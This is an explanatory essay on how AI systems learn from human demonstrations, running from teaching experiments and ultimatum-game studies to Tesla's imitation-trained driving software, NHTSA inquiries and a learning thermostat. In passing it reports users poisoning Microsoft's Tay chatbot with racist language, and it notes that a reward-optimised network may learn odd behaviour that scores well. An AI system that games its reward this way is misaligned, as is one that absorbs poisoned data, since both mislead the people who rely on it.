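*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) measured the benefit in a simulation with an artificial teacher and learner. Two robot arms worked with three coloured blocks and 35 possible goals, such as putting two blocks close together or building a pyramid. Suppose the green block is next to the red one and the teacher wants blue next to green. If the teacher moves the blue block, it ends up near red as well, and the learner cannot tell which pairing was the goal. If the teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead, the goal is clear.

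The researchers trained one teacher only to reach its goals. They trained a second teacher the same way, but with an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from its movements. The second teacher could infer its goal from 95.6% of its demonstrations, compared with 83.4% for the first. In 500 situations chosen because two goals were easy to confuse, the first teacher gave ambiguous demonstrations 64% of the time and the second 9%.

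These figures show how well each teacher could interpret its own demonstrations. The learners were less accurate. Literal learners looked for the goal that would most probably have led them to act as the teacher did. Pragmatic learners also practised making their own goals easy to recognise from their movements, which helped them interpret the teacher's. The table shows how often each learner identified the teacher's goal.

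| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 31% | 69% | 75% |
| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 61% | 76% | 76% |
| Clear teacher, literal learner | 50% | 79% | 80% |
| Clear teacher, pragmatic learner | 69% | 82% | 85% |

A clear teacher raised a literal learner's score by 19 points when there were few demonstrations, but by only 5 points when there were ten times as many. Quantity can therefore make up for much of what an ordinary teacher leaves unclear, which helps anyone with millions of clips from unaware drivers. When demonstrations were scarce, improving the learner helped more than improving the teacher.

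But the simulation made the learner's task easier in two ways. After each guess, the teacher told the learner whether it had the right goal, which an unaware driver can't do. Both teachers were also competent and pursued exactly the goals that the researchers wanted the learner to recognise. More data helped because the ordinary teacher's behaviour was only ambiguous. That teacher had no habits it would have disowned, so the experiment doesn't show that more data would help when a teacher does have them.

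### Why acting naturally can be a poor lesson

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models teaching as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. If she ignores the robot and does what is best for her at each moment, she can end up with less reward than if she had taken the robot into account.

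In their example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. She first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she values staples slightly more. If she acts as though nobody were watching, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. The robot learns only that she prefers staples. Since she might prefer them strongly, it makes 90 of them, and the total value is 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If she made one of each, the robot would conclude that she valued them about equally and make 50 of each, for a total of 51, which is about 4 more than she gets by taking the extra 0.02 at the start.

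She did exactly what she preferred, not something she did by mistake or out of bad habit. It was still a poor lesson because the robot had to apply it on a much larger scale. Similarly, the driver saves a few seconds on one morning by rolling through, but a car company might apply what it learns from her at every junction its cars drive through. She could easily make a full stop, but she has no reason to do so for a learner she doesn't know about.

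Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) that building a learner to expect teaching is riskier than building it not to. A learner that expects teaching assumes that the person chose each action for its benefit, so it reads more into the action. If the person was only getting on with her day, the learner will draw conclusions that her actions don't support.

The error can be large, as the example of the driver shows. If the learner treats her as an ordinary driver, one roll through an empty junction lowers its belief that she cares about stop signs from 50% to 18%. Suppose it instead wrongly assumes that she is teaching and chooses between a stop and a roll by the formula for showing, with α set to 4. The same roll then lowers its belief to 0.2%, because a teacher who cared about stop signs would almost never show it a roll. That is a larger drop than three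 rolls would cause if the learner treated her as an ordinary driver.

Milli and Dragan's proof is short. It compares two kinds of person and two kinds of robot in a game where both sides want the same outcome. An ordinary person acts as if unobserved, and a literal robot responds to her in the best possible way. A teaching person responds in the best possible way to the literal robot, and a pedagogic robot responds in the best possible way to the teaching person. If U is the payoff they share, then:

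U(ordinary, pedagogic) ≤ U(ordinary, literal) ≤ U(teaching, literal) ≤ U(teaching, pedagogic)

Each step follows from one of these definitions. The literal robot is the best response to an ordinary person, so the pedagogic robot cannot do better with her. The teaching person is the best response to the literal robot, so an ordinary person cannot do better with it. The pedagogic robot is the best response to the teaching person, so the literal robot cannot do better with her. The worst of the four pairings is therefore the pedagogic robot with an ordinary person, where the robot expects teaching and the person isn't giving any. The opposite error, in which a literal robot learns from a person who is teaching, leaves both at least as well off as if the person had not tried to teach.

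For data from unaware people, then, the literal assumption is safer, although a literal learner can still mistake a habit for a preference.

### What people change when they hear that an AI is learning

In the grid experiments, the researchers told participants to teach and paid them to do it well. Most people whose data trains AI systems would at most be told that their data is used this way, without being told how to behave. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, of Washington University in St. Louis, have studied this situation using the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

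Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) reported two of these experiments in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. In the first, they recruited 217 people to accept or reject 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and reminded them of this in every round with a picture of a webcam. These participants rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than those who had heard nothing about training. The two groups treated the fairer offers alike.

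These participants might just have been trying to get better offers for themselves later. The second experiment, with 339 recruits, added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and its acceptance rates did not differ detectably from those of people training an AI for themselves. Both training groups also rejected more offers of $4.

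Participants gave up very little money by rejecting an offer. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round of 24, so rejecting $3 lost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge the low stakes and point to other research in which people accepted unfair offers more often when more money was involved. A driver who is running late and has to stop fully at every empty junction might care more about the lost time than these participants did about the money.

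The researchers also didn't tell participants how the AI would learn. It might have copied their sense of fairness or looked for the lowest offer they would accept, and the best way to teach it would depend on which it did. Participants had therefore reached only the third degree of awareness, but that was enough to change their behavior.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended the work to five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. The pattern held in all five, whether or not participants could benefit from the training. The researchers then invited people back to play again and told them that their choices would not train anything. Those who had trained an AI still rejected unfair offers more often. The researchers conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit.

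If that is right, a company may not be able to ask people to teach for a while and then return to recording their natural behaviour, because the teaching session would have changed it. The change might be welcome in a driver who went on making full stops, but the company would be wrong to treat her later clips as a record of how people drive when nobody has asked them to teach.

It isn't clear why people changed their behavior. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's account of the research, notes that the experimenters didn't ask participants about their motives. Kool suggests there that people may not have felt much obligation to make AI more ethical and could "just be taking the easy way out". He adds that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

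In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had participants train an AI to respond to offers. In a later session, the participants or other people would make proposals to it. A participant who wanted as much money as possible should have accepted unfair offers, since this would pay her immediately and teach the AI to accept unfair offers from her later. Across three experiments, people who were training the AI rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that participants relied on intuition and did not deliberate about their own gain.

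The evidence is good that these people weren't scheming to earn more money, but weaker that they weren't thinking. Somebody might reflect carefully and decide that she wants AI systems to insist on fair treatment, even if she would earn more from one that accepted unfair treatment. Her choices would look the same as those of somebody who hadn't reflected. Researchers trying to infer teachers' goals therefore face the same problem of inferring goals from behaviour.

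Treiman and colleagues describe the shift as a bias in the training data, but whether it is one depends on what the system is for. Engineers who want to predict which offers people accept in ordinary life will get the wrong answer from people who know they are teaching. If the goal is instead a system that makes offers people consider fair, a rejection from somebody who would normally have taken the $3 may be more useful than their usual acceptance.

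The most recent study suggests that many people who have agreed to teach an AI remain unaware in practice that they are doing so. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants choose whether their data would train an AI and whether to read about how the training worked. Most opted in, and most did not read the information. Those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read rejected more unfair offers. The readers chose to read, so they may have been more conscientious to begin with, but the result fits the earlier experiments, which showed participants a reminder in every round.

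### The question people think they are answering

People who know they are producing data can still give different answers depending on what they think the data is for. Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, asked people to label material that might break a rule. In one case the material was pictures of dogs, and the rule was a block of flats' ban on aggressive dogs. Some participants answered only factual questions, such as whether the dog looked aggressive. Others saw the rule and said whether the dog broke it.

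The factual answers implied more violations than the answers about whether the rule was broken, though the two sets should have matched if breaking the rule only meant having the banned feature. The average difference between the two sets of labels ranged from 8% for clothes judged against a dress code to 20% for the dogs. People who say that a dog looks aggressive are apparently not always willing to say that its owner has broken the rule. A system that learned from the factual labels and then enforced the rule would be harsher than the people who labelled the pictures.

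Everybody in this experiment knew that they were labelling and only the question changed, so it tests the effect of the question, not of awareness of training. That narrower effect matters to anyone who hopes to repair data from unaware teachers by asking people about it afterwards. Suppose a company shows drivers a clip and asks "Did this car come to a complete stop?" The answers would describe what happened. If it asked "Should a car drive like this?", some of the same drivers might excuse a slow roll on an empty street, and others might condemn a car that stopped legally but frightened a cyclist. A company that wants to know which behaviour people endorse has to ask the second question.

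### When knowing makes the data worse

The informed teachers described so far mostly tried to help, but some people use the same knowledge to mislead a system. In 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users tried to teach it racist and sexist language, and Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours, according to a 2023 paper by Treiman and colleagues. This was data poisoning, and only people who knew that the system was learning from them could have attempted it.

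Milder kinds of gaming are much more common. Companies that recommend songs or videos usually assume that a user's reaction to an item depends only on the item. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, contrast two kinds of user. A *naive* user responds to each recommendation in the way that she enjoys most at that moment. A *strategic* user also considers how her response will affect later recommendations, so she chooses the behaviour that gives her the greatest total enjoyment over the whole series:

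naive: choose B to maximise U(Z, B)

strategic: choose a policy to maximise the expected value of U(Z₁, B₁) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

Z is the item on offer, B is what the user does with it, U is her enjoyment and T is the number of recommendations she expects. If T is 1, the two users behave the same way. If she expects more recommendations, a strategic user might scroll past a cat video she would enjoy because she doesn't want a feed full of cats.

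Cen and colleagues tested this on 750 people with a music player they had built. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. They told the other half only that the researchers would use their behaviour to learn about people's tastes in music. Everybody first listened as they normally would, and then read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. The recommendations did not depend on which description a person read, so any difference in behaviour came from what people believed.

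Participants told that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it relied mainly on how long they listened. Promising participants recommendations also changed their behaviour on nearly every measure, which suggests that they were trying to improve the recommendations they would get. Cen and colleagues argue that a wish to please the experimenters cannot explain the main results.

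In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they behave strategically on real platforms. Some ignore songs or videos they like so that the platform won't recommend too many similar ones. Others keep separate accounts for different moods or switch to a private browsing window. Records from these platforms therefore already contain both naive and strategic behaviour, and the platforms have no easy way to tell them apart.

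Some of this gaming could help a system learn what people endorse. Someone who skips a guilty-pleasure song is separating what she enjoys now from what she wants more of, a distinction missing from a naive user's record. But she intends the signal for one algorithm, as she understands it. If she misunderstands that algorithm, or if the company later uses her record to train a different one, the system may treat the skip as evidence that she dislikes the music.

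Strategic behaviour can also distort what a system learns about whole groups. Andreas Haupt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Chara Podimata (2023) modelled this mathematically in *Recommending to Strategic Users*. According to Cen and colleagues' summary of the result, users can end up exaggerating how much their tastes differ from other people's, and this affects minorities in particular. For example, a listener with unusual tastes might avoid a popular song she likes in case the algorithm groups her with the majority. A company that treated her listening history as a true record of her tastes would conclude that similar listeners dislike popular songs.

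People may act differently when they are watched, even if they have no reason to steer a machine. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants received advice from an AI while doing a task that paid them for correct answers. Those who were told that a member of the research team would review how they used the advice followed it less and got fewer answers right, although the payment terms were the same. The experiment tested the effect of being watched by a person, not of training a machine, so it is only indirect evidence of how people behave when they know they are teaching. But a worker who knows that her screen is training a system may well suspect that a manager can see it too, and the system would then learn from work she had done worse than usual.

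Data from people who don't know they are teaching has an advantage because it records what they do when they aren't trying to teach, improve their feed or impress anyone. If a researcher wants to know how long people listen to a song or how drivers behave at an empty junction, telling those people they are being measured may change what they do.

### Which data for which purpose

A self-driving car has to predict what other drivers will do at stop signs, because a car approaching from the side may roll through. For this purpose, clips of drivers who don't know they are teaching the system are the right data. If every clip in the training set came from people who knew they were teaching, the system would predict that everyone will stop fully, and it might pull out in front of a driver who wasn't going to stop.

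The car also has to choose its own actions. This requires information about what people endorse, and a driver who knows she is teaching can provide a few well-chosen examples of cases that ordinary clips leave ambiguous. Where skill matters more than judgment, such as in keeping a smooth line through a bend, ordinary driving is plentiful and probably better. A system that copies behaviour also needs demonstrations without the detours that help a system infer goals.

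Records of the same person both when she knows she is teaching and when she doesn't could help a company work out how often she acts out of habit. The driver who cares about stop signs but acts out of habit on 80% of her approaches rolls through 76% of empty junctions. Suppose her roll rate falls to 20% when she knows she is teaching, because she then attends to every junction. If the learner also knew that she rolls 90% of the time when acting out of habit, it could calculate the share of approaches she ordinarily drives by habit as (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 80%. It could not infer this share from her ordinary driving alone.

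The calculation assumes that she drives by her real values when she knows she is teaching, which the records cannot confirm. She might be performing, or she might misjudge her own driving, as drivers often do. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because showing is behaviour too. But it is far more plausible that people mostly show what they endorse than that they mostly do what they endorse, at least when they are late for work. The company would have to record her ordinary driving before it told her anything, since Treiman's participants kept their new behaviour after the teaching had stopped.

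## Learning from drivers

Tesla records its customers' ordinary driving, pays people to grade it, and trains a network to imitate the driving that gets good grades. The customers are unaware teachers, so the graders have to decide which of the customers' habits the network should learn.

### From written rules to recordings

Tesla's driver-assistance software, *Full Self-Driving* (FSD), steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to supervise it. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk*, which Greenspun (2023) quotes on his blog, describes how Tesla rebuilt the software. For years the software identified lane markings, pedestrians and signals in the camera images and then applied rules, such as stopping when the light is red. Engineers wrote hundreds of thousands of lines of code to cover complicated situations.

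The newer design chooses the car's path with a neural network that learns from what people did in similar situations. Dhaval Shroff, who worked on it, described it to Musk as "like ChatGPT, but for cars", according to Teslarati. At first the network worked alongside the rules. When Musk livestreamed a drive with version 12 of the software in August 2023, he said that almost none of the 300,000 lines of code in version 11 remained.

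Tesla collects driving footage from eight cameras on each car. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that the cameras each recorded 36 frames a second on that drive, or about a million frames an hour per car. Isaacson writes that Tesla's fleet of almost two million cars was collecting billions of frames a day. If both figures are right, that is a small fraction of what the cameras could record, so Tesla must leave out most of the driving before anybody grades it.

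Human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, then watch and grade clips. Isaacson reports that when somebody asked whether the network would only be as good as the average driver, Shroff said no, "because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Musk told the labellers to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do".

Finally, Tesla trains the network to reproduce the driving in the chosen clips. The team found that the network did not work well with fewer than a million clips and became really good after about 1.5 million. Isaacson writes that the project had analysed 10 million frames by early 2023, although Teslarati's summary of his book gives 10 million clips.

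This is still how Tesla describes its training, both in its dashboard for European regulators and in Ashok Elluswamy's remarks of October 2025.

Imitation has an advantage over rules. Shroff showed Musk a car driving around rubbish bins, debris and fallen traffic cones, sometimes breaking a rule to do so, as a sensible driver would.

The grading also adds a judgment about which behaviour is good, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved cannot come from behaviour alone. But the labellers and Musk make that judgment, not the driver. An Uber passenger gives five stars for a smooth, prompt ride, which can include a gentle roll through an empty junction. To mark that roll down, a labeller has to consider the law as well as the passenger's comfort.

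It also matters whether Tesla selects good clips or good drivers. Isaacson describes labellers grading videos, whereas The Robot Report, drawing on the same book, describes employees identifying the best drivers. Selecting good drivers would do little about rolling stops, because an excellent driver may roll through stop signs every day. Grading each clip could remove them, as long as the labellers count a rolling stop as a fault.

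### How many drivers stop

This problem appeared briefly in the August 2023 livestream. Musk told viewers that no line of code made the car stop at a stop sign. "It is just doing what people do," he said, according to EV A2Z. At one junction the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping.

Kothari reports that Elluswamy, who was in the car, said only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, however, Musk put the figure at barely 5% and his companion corrected him to 0.5%. The claim comes from Tesla's own staff, speaking informally about the company's data, and neither outlet provides that data.

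It isn't clear what the figure measures, either. In Kothari's version, it seems to mean that drivers make a full stop on one approach in 200. In Notebookcheck's, 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs, which is a much weaker claim. If every driver stopped fully on 90% of approaches and Tesla looked at 50 approaches by each of them, the probability that a driver stopped fully every time would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The figure could therefore be 0.5% whether drivers almost never stop fully or nearly always do.

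A network trained to imitate a representative sample of approaches would hardly ever stop in one case and would stop nine times in ten in the other.

Musk also said on the livestream that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. This suggests imitating drivers alone had not produced enough full stops, which fits Elluswamy's remark that people rarely make them. The car's behaviour on the same drive suggests the extra training had not yet fully worked.

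In this case, somebody outside the company noticed the difference between what people do and what a car should do. The law defines a correct stop and anybody with a camera can check for one, so regulators could insist on it. Nobody has an equally clear standard for how closely a car should follow a cyclist, or how late it may brake for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. A network could pick up drivers' habits in those situations without anybody objecting.

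### The rolling stop that engineers wrote

Tesla's cars had also rolled through stop signs before the company changed to imitation, and for a different reason. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a function that engineers had designed and released in October 2020. It let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it met seven conditions:

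1. The function was switched on in the car's settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had enough visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Musk defended the function on Twitter, writing that "there were no safety issues", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the function. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, the company agreed to disable it on 53,822 cars.

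The engineers openly chose to allow a common human habit, and a regulator could read the seven conditions and argue with any of them. A network that had learned from clips to roll might follow similar conditions or might leave out the one about visibility, and nobody could find out which by reading a list.

Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta in February 2023, before it released version 12. NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour included incomplete stops at stop signs, driving straight on from a turn-only lane, entering a junction on a yellow light and responding too little to changes in the speed limit. Several of these behaviours come up again in NHTSA's later inquiries, but they were already present before version 12, so imitation cannot be their only cause.

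### The regulator's inquiries

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and nobody killed. Most of the evidence is allegations by drivers, and some reports describe more than one violation.

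| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports under a federal order | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a red light, or not stopping properly for one | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The number of complaints has since risen from 44 to 62. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a list of questions the agency sent Tesla in December 2025, cites the 62 complaints along with 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Ott's Associated Press article, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, compares the 62 with the 58 from October, but the 58 included crash and media reports.

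NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer, five weeks longer than it had first allowed. In March 2026 the agency moved a different FSD investigation, into crashes in poor visibility, to a more advanced stage. Electrek noted that the inquiry into traffic violations was still running separately.

The second inquiry is much smaller. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. On 9 October it opened a review, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026), which covers about 1,000 vehicles and four reports, three of them from social media, with no crashes. By 13 October the agency had not decided whether to grant the petition, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

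NHTSA does not attribute the behaviour to imitation in either opening document. In the larger inquiry, it is mainly asking whether the software detects signals and signs properly and whether drivers get enough warning to step in. It gives no cause for the alleged speeding.

Copied habits seem unlikely to explain most of the incidents in the larger inquiry. Few drivers turn into oncoming traffic, and a labeller looking for five-star driving would be unlikely to approve a clip of it. Copying is a more likely explanation for speeding near schools, because many otherwise competent drivers do it and a clip of someone going slightly too fast looks ordinary. But a car can also speed because it has the wrong limit. In September 2026, Claims Journal reported a Belgian safety group's finding that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits.

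Tesla's answers could help distinguish between these explanations. For each crash, NHTSA asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing how the system classified the signals and signs, whether it was right, and what it planned to do. If the system classified a red light as green, it misperceived the light. If it classified the light as red and planned to go anyway, the fault is in how it chooses actions, and engineers would have reason to examine what it learned from people.

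### Copying a cue instead of a cause

A network can also learn the wrong lesson from good driving. Training makes it rely on whatever predicts the driver's actions in the recordings, which may not be what caused them. Researchers call this mistake *causal confusion*.

Suppose a network has to predict, ten times a second, whether a driver is braking, which makes 600 predictions for a one-minute clip. She brakes once, for five seconds, at a stop sign. A rule that repeats whatever she did a tenth of a second earlier gets only two predictions wrong, one when she presses the brake and one when she releases it. The rule is right 99.7% of the time without using the camera.

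If the car follows this rule on the road, it never brakes. During training, the previous action was always the driver's, so the rule relied on her decision to stop. When the car drives itself, the previous action is its own, so it has no earlier braking to copy.

More clips of the same kind don't solve the problem, because people in them also keep braking for several seconds. Hiding the previous action from the network helps less than one might expect, since the car's falling speed also shows that the driver has been braking. Giving a network more information can therefore make it drive worse if that information contains an easier cue.

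A network could learn a similar shortcut at traffic lights. When a driver's light turns green, the cars beside her usually move off too, so the network could learn to go when the next lane goes. That would be right at most junctions but wrong where the next lane has its own light. An incident on Musk's livestream looks similar. Electrek reported that the car began to move on a red light after detecting a green light for another lane, and Musk had to take over. The cause may instead have been a simple error in matching lights to lanes, and the video can't show which it was.

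The driver in the recordings drove correctly, braking at the sign and waiting for her own light, so asking her whether she endorsed her driving wouldn't reveal the problem. A driver who knew she was teaching could help by choosing junctions where cues that usually occur together don't, for example by waiting at a red light while the next lane moves. Ordinary clips contain some of these cases, but engineers have to notice that they need them and then find them.

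### One habit in every car

All cars with the same version of the software share what the network has learned, so a driver's habit has a different effect once the network copies it, even if the copy is accurate.

If the cars always take the most likely action, a habit that only a slight majority of drivers had becomes the behaviour of the whole fleet. The careful minority has no effect on what the cars do at a junction.

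Mistakes also become concentrated. If 1,000 drivers a day use each of 100 junctions, and each driver misjudges a junction 1% of the time, there are about ten mistakes a day at every junction, or 1,000 in total. A network that handles 99 of the junctions perfectly and misjudges the last one every time would also make 1,000 mistakes a day, but they would all happen at one junction, where people would face a hundred times the risk they faced before.

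In a possible example from the NHTSA investigation, several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state's police and transport authority, the agency concluded that the problem might be repeatable. It understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. NHTSA did not trace the problem to training data, but the incidents show how a fault in shared software can recur at a single place.

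Joppa also shows that shared software has an advantage over human drivers' habits, because a company can correct the software everywhere at once. Tesla disabled the rolling-stop function on nearly 54,000 cars with a software update.

But a company has to notice a bad habit before it can correct it, and the drivers it came from can do little to help. Suppose one rolling stop in ten million ends in a crash. A driver who makes two a day would expect to wait about 13,700 years for a crash, so she would conclude from experience that rolling stops are safe. If 2.9 million cars each make two a day, there is a crash about once every 41 hours. The same number of human drivers who did this would crash just as often, but each would be choosing for herself, based on her own experience. A car company makes one choice for the whole fleet, and it has enough data to know how many crashes that choice causes.

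### Whether people want a car that drives like them

Tesla's labellers judge clips on behalf of the public. A company could instead let each customer's car learn from that customer, so that nobody's car picked up a stranger's habits, but this would be a good solution only if people wanted their cars to drive the way they do.

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway and turning left at a light. The researchers told them to drive as they would on real roads.

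At a later session, the students sat as passengers while a simulated self-driving car performed some of the same tasks in four styles. One style was aggressive, and one was *defensive*, meaning the car left more room and approached junctions more slowly. The third was another participant's, and the fourth was the student's own driving from the first session. The researchers had disguised the student's own driving by changing the scenery, reordering the tasks and smoothing out jerky steering, and the students didn't know it was included. They rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

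Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. One student, watching a replay of their own driving, said the car was leaving more room than they would have. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they *think* they drive.

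The study is small, and some of its results are weaker than this conclusion suggests. Six of the 15 students never preferred a style other than their own. The preference for defensive driving was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one of the other two, changing lanes behind a slowing car, the students on average chose a *less* defensive style than their own. The main statistical tests also treat each student's ratings on the four tasks as separate data points, although four ratings from one person are less informative than ratings from four people.

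The students were partly right about themselves. They did better than chance, since a person guessing among four styles would be wrong about 75% of the time. There was also a modest correlation of 0.40 between how defensive they thought they were and how defensive they actually were.

The stronger correlation, 0.86, was between the style the students preferred and the style they thought was their own. Basu and colleagues take this to mean that people prefer the style they think is theirs, but the causation could run the other way. Someone who enjoys a ride may assume it resembles her own driving because she thinks she drives well. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since the students gave both ratings after the same ride.

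Most of the students were between 18 and 24, and the simulator did not move, so they could not feel the car brake or swerve. They also chose from four styles and may have wanted a different one. The researchers acknowledge the limits of the simulator and the four styles, and suggest repeating the work in a more realistic simulator.

Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021) describes a larger survey with a similar result. Mehrdad Nojoumian and Jamie Craig asked 352 people 46 questions about how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive, covering speed, following distance, changing lanes and overtaking. Most people wanted the car to drive less aggressively than they did, but those who trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted one that drove the way they did.

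The survey is much bigger than the simulator study, but it relies on people's descriptions of their own driving, which the simulator study gives some reason to doubt. The students preferred what they believed was their own style, whereas most people in the survey wanted something calmer than the driving they reported. Perhaps people find it easier to admit to aggressive driving in a questionnaire than to recognise it as a passenger. Both studies still suggest that a car trained to copy its owner would often drive more aggressively than she wanted.

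This doesn't prove that people disapprove of the way they drive. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when somebody else was in control. A driver may reasonably accept a small gap when she is driving and object to the same gap when a machine is. The car would then be wrong to copy her driving, even though she approves of it as her own.

The results also point to a problem with asking drivers for deliberate demonstrations. A driver who knows she is teaching can show a full stop because she knows what one looks like, but she may find it harder to show the following distance she would like as a passenger if she doesn't know what distance she normally keeps. Basu and colleagues suggest that a system should also learn from other kinds of input. One way to get such input is to let people ride in several driving styles and rate them, as the students did.

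### Adding a score to imitation

Engineers can also correct some faults of imitation by scoring what happens when the network drives. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that earn a higher score more likely. Engineers can combine this with imitation by training the policy π to maximise:

score(π) = average reward − w × average loss

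The engineers write the reward function, which might, for example, subtract points for a collision or for leaving the road. The loss is the behavioural cloning loss, which is high when the policy gives a low probability to what people did. The weight w sets how much staying close to human behaviour matters. A very large w gives nearly pure imitation. If w is zero, human behaviour has no effect on training, and the network may learn strange ways of driving that score well.

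This works well against causal confusion. A network that repeats its last action never brakes, so it hits the first stationary car in the simulator and loses points. Training then moves it away from that rule without anyone having to identify the false cue it had learned. The imitation term still preserves the many skills that are hard to specify in a reward function, such as edging past a delivery van without alarming anyone.

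Rolling stops are harder to correct. When the junction is empty, a car that rolls through hits nothing and loses nothing, so a reward function that only penalises crashes leaves the habit alone. Engineers have to add a penalty for the roll itself. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that people roll on 90% of approaches to an empty junction. The policy with the highest score then depends on how large the penalty is compared with w:

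| Penalty for each roll | Share of approaches on which the car rolls |
|---|---|
| none | 90% |
| 1 × w | 68% |
| 2 × w | 41% |
| 5 × w | 18% |
| 10 × w | 9% |

A small penalty makes the habit less frequent but doesn't remove it, because the imitation term keeps pulling the policy back towards what people do. If the car always takes its most likely action, it switches from always rolling to always stopping when the penalty passes 1.6 × w. Other parts of the reward can make the habit more frequent. If the engineers also reward arriving sooner, and rolling through earns a bonus of 1 × w, the car rolls on 95% of approaches, more often than the people it learned from.

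The simulator has to be realistic too. If simulated cars and pedestrians always behaved perfectly, the network could avoid crashes in the simulator while taking risks that would cause them on a real street. Engineers can make the traffic realistic with the same ordinary recordings that help a car predict other drivers, but somebody still has to decide how large the penalty should be for failing to stop fully at an empty junction, because the recordings don't provide that number.

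## Household, online and office habits as training data

Regulators could object to Tesla's rolling stops because the law requires a full stop. No law sets the right temperature for a living room or the right number of videos to watch before bed, so if a system learns a bad habit at home or online, often only the user can notice it. Employers have rules, but a recording of an employee's screen may not show whether she followed them.

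### A thermostat that learned from a visit

The Nest thermostat went on sale in October 2011. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) describes it as the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It cost $249, while an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Its Auto-Schedule feature recorded people's temperature changes, built a schedule from them after about a week, and kept revising it as people made more changes.

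The maker did not publish the algorithm, but the basic inference is that somebody who turns the temperature down at seven on a Tuesday evening probably wants it lower at that time in future. This is a reasonable guess about a person with a routine, but it fails when she had a reason that applied only on that day.

Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 households between February and September 2012. In ten of the households, one person also kept a diary for about three weeks, noting when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat, and how they felt about what it did.

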